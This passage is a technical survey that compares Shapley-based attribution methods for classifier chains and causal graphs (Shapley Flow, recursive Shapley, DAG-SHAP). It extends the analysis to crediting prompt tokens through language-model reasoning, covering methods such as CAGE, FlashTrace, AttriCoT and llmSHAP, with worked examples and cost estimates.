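| Recursive Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In Shapley Flow, changing the first feature raises ŷ1 to 0.5 and sends this value along both edges. That already meets the lower threshold, so when the second feature raises ŷ1 to 1, only the value sent to ŷ2 matters. In the recursive method, an edge never carries a partial change. An inactive edge sends the baseline value of 0, which fails both thresholds, so both edges are necessary and share the credit equally.

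It is hard to say which answer is better. The recursive method compares each edge with the baseline, whereas Shapley Flow also accounts for the values that ŷ1 passes through on the way. Each is the unique solution to its own axioms, so proofs of uniqueness can't settle the choice between them. The recursive method's axioms are that the credit flowing into a variable equals the credit flowing out, that equivalent edges get equal credit, that redundant edges get none, and that credits are linear.

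### DAG-SHAP and edge interventions

Sun and colleagues proposed a third method, DAG-SHAP, in 2026. It uses a directed acyclic graph (DAG), whose edges are arrows that form no loops. An edge intervention fixes the value that a variable sends along one edge and leaves its other edges unchanged. DAG-SHAP intervenes on the edges one at a time, recomputes everything downstream after each step, and credits each edge with the resulting change in the average prediction. It then averages each edge's credit over all orders in which the edges into a variable come before the edges out of it. A feature's credit is the sum of the credits of its outgoing edges.

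This allows orders that Shapley Flow forbids, because DAG-SHAP can start on another feature before it has finished with the first. The AND chain has eight valid orders instead of four. In two of them, the direct edge from x1 comes first, and either x1 or x2 then turns ŷ1 on and gets the credit. With (0,0) as the only baseline, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | x1 directly | x1→ŷ1 | x2→ŷ1 | Added by ŷ1 itself |
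|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing credit back | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Recursive Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| DAG-SHAP | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

So DAG-SHAP also gives x2 undeserved credit, though less than passing credit back does. Sun and colleagues prove that their method satisfies a dummy axiom, but the proof applies only if intervening on a feature's edges never affects the output. Here, intervening on x2→ŷ1 does affect the output when the last link has received the new value of x1 and ŷ1 hasn't, a situation that no ordinary change to the features can produce.

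### What does a middle variable add by itself?

Sun and colleagues criticise Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value for letting only the first variables in a graph make a contribution of their own.

The criticism seems too strong for Shapley Flow. When a variable isn't fully determined by its causes, Wang and colleagues attach a noise variable to it, and the edge from that noise variable gets the credit for the part those causes don't explain. The criticism applies better to the recursive Shapley value, which averages over the noise instead of crediting it, although an analyst could add the noise as an extra source.

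It doesn't apply to an ordinary classifier chain, where the features fully determine ŷ1. Even DAG-SHAP gives ŷ1's outgoing edge 0 in the table above. If a chain draws ŷ1 at random, we can treat the random number as another input and credit it like a feature.

Sun and colleagues also say that Shapley Flow breaks efficiency because the credits of all the variables can sum to more than the change in prediction. In the AND chain, x1 has outgoing credit of 1 and ŷ1 has outgoing credit of 0.25, for a total of 1.25. But the 0.25 is already part of x1's credit, so adding the two counts it twice. The credits across any one boundary still sum to 1. For a classifier chain, adding up only the features' credits, without those of the earlier outputs, avoids the double counting.

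### The DAG-SHAP experiments

Sun and colleagues compared DAG-SHAP with four other kinds of Shapley value. Their synthetic dataset has two independent features, X1 and X2, each uniform between 0 and 10. Two more features, X3 and X4, each equal X1 + X2 plus a separate random number from the same range. The target is X1·X3 + X2·X4. They also used the Adult Income data and a dataset on the wages of young men in the United States, with IQ, education and years in the current job as features.

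The table shows the mean absolute error relative to a benchmark, for a neural network and for the tree-based method XGBoost:

| Dataset and model | DAG-SHAP | Marginal | Conditional | Causal, all orders | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, neural network | 6.84 | 19.80 | 31.02 | 58.75 | 78.92 |
| Synthetic, XGBoost | 4.21 | 21.30 | 32.15 | 33.98 | 94.09 |
| Adult Income, neural network | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
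| Adult Income, XGBoost | 0.40 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 0.52 | 2.11 |
| Wages, neural network | 0.08 | 0.27 | 2.44 | 0.52 | 1.76 |
| Wages, XGBoost | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

DAG-SHAP has the lowest error in every row and keeps its lead after adjustment for sampling error, but the benchmark heavily favours it. To build the benchmark, Sun and colleagues split each feature that has several outgoing edges into copies, one per edge, then computed asymmetric causal Shapley values for the copies and added them up. When every variable has exactly one outgoing edge, ordering the variables is the same as ordering the edges, so the benchmark is very nearly DAG-SHAP calculated in another way. The experiment shows that the sampling algorithm works and that the other methods measure different things, but not that DAG-SHAP's attributions are the right ones.

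Sun and colleagues left Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value out of the comparison because, they argue, every feature in these datasets has a contribution of its own. But Wang and colleagues handle such contributions with noise variables, so a comparison was possible. It would have been the most useful one for anyone choosing between methods that credit edges.

### What does each method cost?

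For a chain with two outputs, crediting routes takes little more computation than crediting features. With ten features, the formula for the direct credit requires 1,024 runs of the first classifier and 11,264 runs of the last link for each baseline. These runs give exact Shapley Flow credits without sampling.

Longer chains are harder, because each additional output doubles the number of routes from a feature to the last output. The next table counts runs of individual classifiers for one baseline, in a chain where ten features feed every classifier:

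| Outputs | Exact whole-chain credits | Shapley Flow, one order | DAG-SHAP, one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 30 | 42 |
| 5 | 5,120 | 310 | 300 |
| 14 | 14,336 | 163,830 | 3,234 |

Shapley Flow and DAG-SHAP need many orders for a good estimate. Wang and colleagues sampled 10,000 orders, which would take about 1.6 billion classifier runs for a chain with 14 outputs. Software could often use far fewer runs by abandoning a route as soon as an output on it does not change, since nothing later on that route can change either. This would help most in chains that pass on yes-or-no labels.

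DAG-SHAP scales better because it works through edges, whose number grows far more slowly than the number of routes. Sun and colleagues tested it on a graph with 100 features and 200 edges. With 128 orders and 128 parallel threads, it took 57.5 seconds per example, and two independent estimates differed by about 5%. Their published algorithm handles chains poorly because it shuffles all the edges at random and discards any order that breaks the rules. If two features feed every classifier, one shuffle in three is valid for a chain with two outputs, but only about one in 32 is valid for a chain with three. Longer chains would need a way to generate valid orders directly.

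The recursive Shapley value is quick to compute for linear models, where the time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. For other models, the time for an exact calculation can grow exponentially with the number of edges, so Singal and Michailidis estimate the value by sampling. In a graph with three layers of seven variables, estimating the credit of a single edge took about 90 seconds with 900 samples. With five layers, it took around 7 hours.

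Passing credit back still takes the least computation for long chains of linear or tree-based classifiers. An analyst could use Shapley Flow only for examples where the feature totals from passing credit back differ noticeably from the whole-chain credits.

Gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs, offer another way to save time. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adds up these responses along a path from the baseline to the explained example, and separates each variable's direct effect from its effect through other variables. The paper reports runtimes of minutes, compared with hours for causal and conditional Shapley values. The method could suit a chain of logistic regressions that passes on probabilities, but it can't handle decision trees or yes-or-no labels, because these change in jumps. Its main version also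 follows indirect effects for only one step. If a feature acts through ŷ1 and then ŷ2, the credit goes to ŷ1, and tracing it back to the feature requires an extended version.

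## Does text generated one token at a time raise the same problem?

A language model writes text one token at a time, and each token becomes an input to the next step. This makes the model a classifier chain. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, describe each step as a classification over the vocabulary, the full list of tokens the model can choose from. The prompt x supplies the features and the generated tokens are the outputs. At step t, the model computes

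P(yt | x, y1, …, yt−1)

and picks yt, usually at random according to these probabilities. One network computes every link, and the order of the chain is the order of writing.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a prompt states that Ann has 3 apples and Bob has 4, and asks for the total. The model writes "3 + 4 = 7" and then answers "7". If we delete the sentence about Bob but leave the reasoning in place, the model will probably still answer 7, because it can copy the sum. Attributing only the final step, from the reasoning to the answer, therefore gives the sentence about Bob almost no weight. But if the model had to write its reasoning again without that sentence, nothing in the prompt would lead it to 7.

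### How much credit stays on the generated text?

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how credit for each next token was divided among the earlier tokens, using the small open model OLMoE and 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. On average, 29% of the credit went to tokens the model had already generated, 25% to the question, 10% to standing instructions, and 36% to formatting tokens.

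Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such figures that the prompt hardly mattered. For example, if a model invents a fact while summarising a document, most of the credit may fall on the preceding words of the summary. Nguyen recommends holding those words fixed and dividing credit only among the document's tokens. In the experiment, excluding the generated tokens changed about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens.

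This still explains only the last step, so a passage in the document gets no credit for influencing the invented fact through the words the model wrote before it. Nguyen notes that the credits add up only to the prompt's contribution given the earlier text. The thought attribution task defined in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) has the same limit, since it treats both the question and the model's reasoning as inputs to the final response.

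Longer reasoning seems to make the problem worse. In a pilot study of only one example, *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the reasoning's share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. The share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% when the model answered directly to below 10% when it reasoned first. This is what one would expect when the model can copy its final answer from an earlier output.

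### CAGE sums over every route

Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, passes credit back through the generated text. It usually works with whole sentences to save computation:

1. Use an existing attribution method to score the influence of every earlier sentence on each generated sentence.
2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide each generated sentence's scores by their total, so that they become shares that sum to 1.
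4. Multiply the shares along each route from the prompt to the answer, and add up the routes.

Here are some invented scores for the apples, with the resulting shares in brackets:

| Sentence explained | Ann's apples | Bob's apples | "3 + 4 = 7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 + 4 = 7" | 2 (0.5) | 2 (0.5) | not an input |
| "The answer is 7" | 1 (0.2) | −1 (0) | 4 (0.8) |

If we count only direct influence on the answer, Ann's apples get all of the prompt's credit. CAGE also counts indirect influence, so it assigns 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.6 to Ann's apples and 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4 to Bob's.

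Listing the routes would be hopeless for a long text. After 1,000 generated tokens, each prompt token has 2^1000 routes to the next one, a number with more than 300 digits. But if A is the matrix of shares, A² contains the totals for all two-step routes, A³ those for all three-step routes, and so on. The sum has a short formula:

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)^(−1)

where I is the identity matrix. This is the same recursion as in Shapley Chains, except that Shapley Chains makes negative credits positive and CAGE drops them. CAGE also reports shares of 1, not amounts of change in the prediction.

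Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four open Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, using five methods to produce the initial scores. The tasks were maths problems, questions that need several steps, and repeating facts from a list. They blanked out prompt sentences, starting with the most credited, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE beat the direct-only version of the same method in all 120 comparisons, which used two closely related measures. For example, on the multi-step questions with Qwen 3 8B, it lowered the area under the probability curve from 0.305 to 0.230 (lower is better) when the initial scores came from blanking out one sentence at a time.

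A second test is less convincing. Walker and Ewetz added irrelevant sentences to the maths problems and counted how many relevant sentences received between half and one and a half times the share they would get if the credit were split equally among the relevant sentences. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. But an explanation can do well on this measure by spreading credit evenly over all the sentences, including the irrelevant ones. With three relevant sentences and two irrelevant ones, giving each sentence 20% would get a perfect score, because any share from 17% to 50% counts.

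### FlashTrace stops after a few steps

Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, works with tokens and explains the whole answer at once:

1. Divide the credit for the answer among the prompt and reasoning tokens, as shares that sum to 1.
2. Set aside the prompt's shares, and call the reasoning's total share ρ0.
3. Explain the reasoning tokens together, weighting each by the share it has just received.
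4. Multiply the prompt's new shares by ρ0 and add them to those set aside.

Each repetition, or hop, multiplies by the share that is still on the reasoning:

final credit = w0 + ρ0 · w1 + ρ0 · ρ1 · w2 + …

where w0, w1 and w2 are the prompt's shares in successive rounds. The shares come from the network's internal vectors. A token scores highly if the vectors being explained would shrink without its contribution, and no score can be negative.

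In the apples example, one hop gives the same 0.6 and 0.4 as CAGE, but the results differ when one reasoning step builds on another. If 80% of the credit stays on the reasoning each time, one hop assigns 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.36 of the credit to the prompt and discards the other 0.64. Facts that influence the answer only through several reasoning steps may therefore rank too low.

Stopping early and adding up the vectors of all the explained tokens before scoring them both save time. FlashTrace took under 20 seconds to explain 5,000 generated tokens. IFR, which follows the flow of information through the network's layers, was the fastest of the other methods and took more than 38 minutes.

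Pan and colleagues used Qwen 3 8B for most of their tests. In one, they hid a chain of assignments such as X1 = 5 and X2 = X1 among filler text in the prompt. For a chain of ten assignments, FlashTrace ranked 51% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, compared with 17% for the next-best method. On simpler retrieval tasks, its results were often close to IFR's.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from following the reasoning. In a deletion test on multi-step questions, where lower scores are better, FlashTrace scored 0.128 and IFR scored 0.146. With no hops, FlashTrace scored 0.127. A related score improved only slightly with one hop, from 0.209 to 0.205. Pan and colleagues describe the gain from the first hop as significant, but these figures suggest that on this task FlashTrace's advantage over IFR comes from how it scores the answer.

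Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Evidence* that following only some of the routes misses evidence spread over many words. In one of their examples, a model identifies a person in a picture partly from an officer's cap. A patch showing the cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct influence, 51st by its strongest route, and 2nd when they added up all the routes.

The VTRACE method multiplies a route's weight by a constant for every step. It does not make the weights into each token sum to 1, so many weak routes can add up to a large score. This helps when evidence is scattered, but the scores no longer divide a fixed total and are useful only for ranking.

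### Do the same distortions occur?

Normalised weights can still give credit to an input that has no effect. In the chain where ŷ1 is x1 OR x2 and ŷ2 is x1 AND ŷ1, x2 never affects the final output. If Shapley values supply the initial scores for the example (1,1), x1 and ŷ1 have shares of 0.75 and 0.25 in the last link, and x1 and x2 have equal shares in the first. CAGE and the FlashTrace formula therefore both give x2 a credit of 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.125. Similarly, in generated text, a detail in the prompt could get credit for leading to a reasoning step even if the answer would have been the same without it.

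Dropping negative scores causes a different error from taking absolute values. In the chain where ŷ1 is "x1 AND NOT x2" and ŷ2 copies it, both outputs are 0 for the example (1,1). Methods for generated text explain the probability of what the model actually wrote, so here we explain the output 0:

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-chain Shapley values | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| Shapley Chains as written | +0.0625 | +0.1875 |
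| CAGE, scaled to the same total | 0 | +0.25 |

CAGE avoids the wrong sign that Shapley Chains gives x1, but it leaves out x1's opposition altogether.

Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the negative scores. When they removed both the clipping and the normalisation, the deletion score on 100 multi-step questions with Qwen 3 8B rose from 0.186 to 0.214. In some examples, the credits grew enormously or changed sign from step to step. The choice made little difference when they produced the initial scores in a different way.

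This doesn't contradict the result that signed weights are exact for linear chains, because raw scores for text are not converted into credit per unit of change. Multiplying the raw scores combines a prompt sentence's effect on the log-probability of a reasoning step with a different quantity, the effect of deleting that step on the answer.

Normalising puts the scores on a common scale but hides how much the context mattered. The model might write "Let's work this out" after almost any question, yet the shares for that sentence sum to 1, as do the shares for a calculation that depends on every number in the prompt.

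*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that removes one piece of text at a time, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how the log-probability of each later piece changes. It keeps the signs of these changes and doesn't multiply them along routes. The resulting table of direct influences gives a separate last-link explanation for each piece of generated text. In tests on four reasoning models and five datasets, AttriCoT predicted the effect of removing text better than an earlier masking method, by 15–30% on grade-school maths.

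Removing one piece of the input at a time can miss a fact that appears twice, because deleting either copy changes nothing and both get a score of zero. Wei and colleagues also tested a version that removes some random pairs of pieces, which could detect the fact if one of the pairs contains both copies.

### Scoring the old text or writing it again

Pan and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues test their attributions by removing parts of the prompt and measuring the joint log-probability of the original reasoning and answer, with the earlier tokens held fixed at each step. The test shows how strongly the prompt supports the whole text, not whether the answer depends on the prompt. If a model copies a fact into its reasoning but doesn't use it to reach the answer, deleting the fact from the prompt still lowers the probability of the copied sentence.

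An analyst could measure the effect on the answer directly by borrowing the natural effects from mediation analysis. In the apples example, change Bob's 4 to a 6:

- Keep the old reasoning, "3 + 4 = 7", and see whether the answer changes. This gives the natural direct effect.
- Restore the old prompt, replace the reasoning with what the model writes for the new one, such as "3 + 6 = 9", and see whether the answer changes. This gives the natural indirect effect.

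Both checks combine a prompt with reasoning written for a different prompt. Unlike in the OR chain, every such combination is possible if the model samples from its full vocabulary, but many are so unlikely that the model's behaviour on them may reveal little about normal use.

### Shapley values with a new response each time

The counterpart of the whole-chain function is to have the model write a new response for each set of known prompt parts. *TokenSHAP* (2024) uses a random sample of sets and measures how closely the words of each response match those of the original. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses every set and has a separate language model compare the meanings of the responses. This approach includes influence that passes through the model's reasoning, because the model writes that reasoning again for each set.

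Sampling creates a problem that an ordinary classifier chain doesn't have. With two prompt parts, the formula adds half of v({1}) to the credit of part 1 and subtracts half of it from the credit of part 2. The two halves cancel in the total if v({1}) has the same value both times. But if the model responds twice to part 1 alone, and the responses score 0.8 and 0.6, the total is off by 0.1, so efficiency fails.

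Naudot and colleagues solve this by storing one response for each set and reusing it. The credits then sum correctly, but they depend on which responses the model happened to give, and they may make the model look more predictable than it is. Storing the average of several responses for each set would reduce the influence of chance, and the credits would still sum correctly.

Storing responses also saves computation. Naudot and colleagues tested their method on GPT-4.1 mini by asking which disease best explained a list of four to ten symptoms. Ten symptoms require 1,024 responses with storage and 10,240 without. Even with storage, a model that reasons at length would need about 2 million tokens to explain a single answer, assuming 2,000 tokens per response.

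They also tried removing only one symptom at a time, which needs 11 responses for ten symptoms. The resulting credits matched the full calculation less consistently. Working with three neighbouring symptoms at a time fell between these two methods in both the number of responses needed and the stability of the credits.

Comparing whole responses also makes the credits harder to interpret. Two responses may name different diseases but be similar in most other ways, so a symptom that changes the diagnosis could get little credit. For a question with a definite answer, the probability of that answer would be a better payoff.

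Regenerating the response gives each part of the prompt its full credit but doesn't show how much of that credit passed through the reasoning. To estimate this indirect contribution, one could repeat the calculation with the same payoff and the original reasoning held fixed, then subtract the results from the full credits. This method counts any effect that needs both the direct route and the reasoning as direct.
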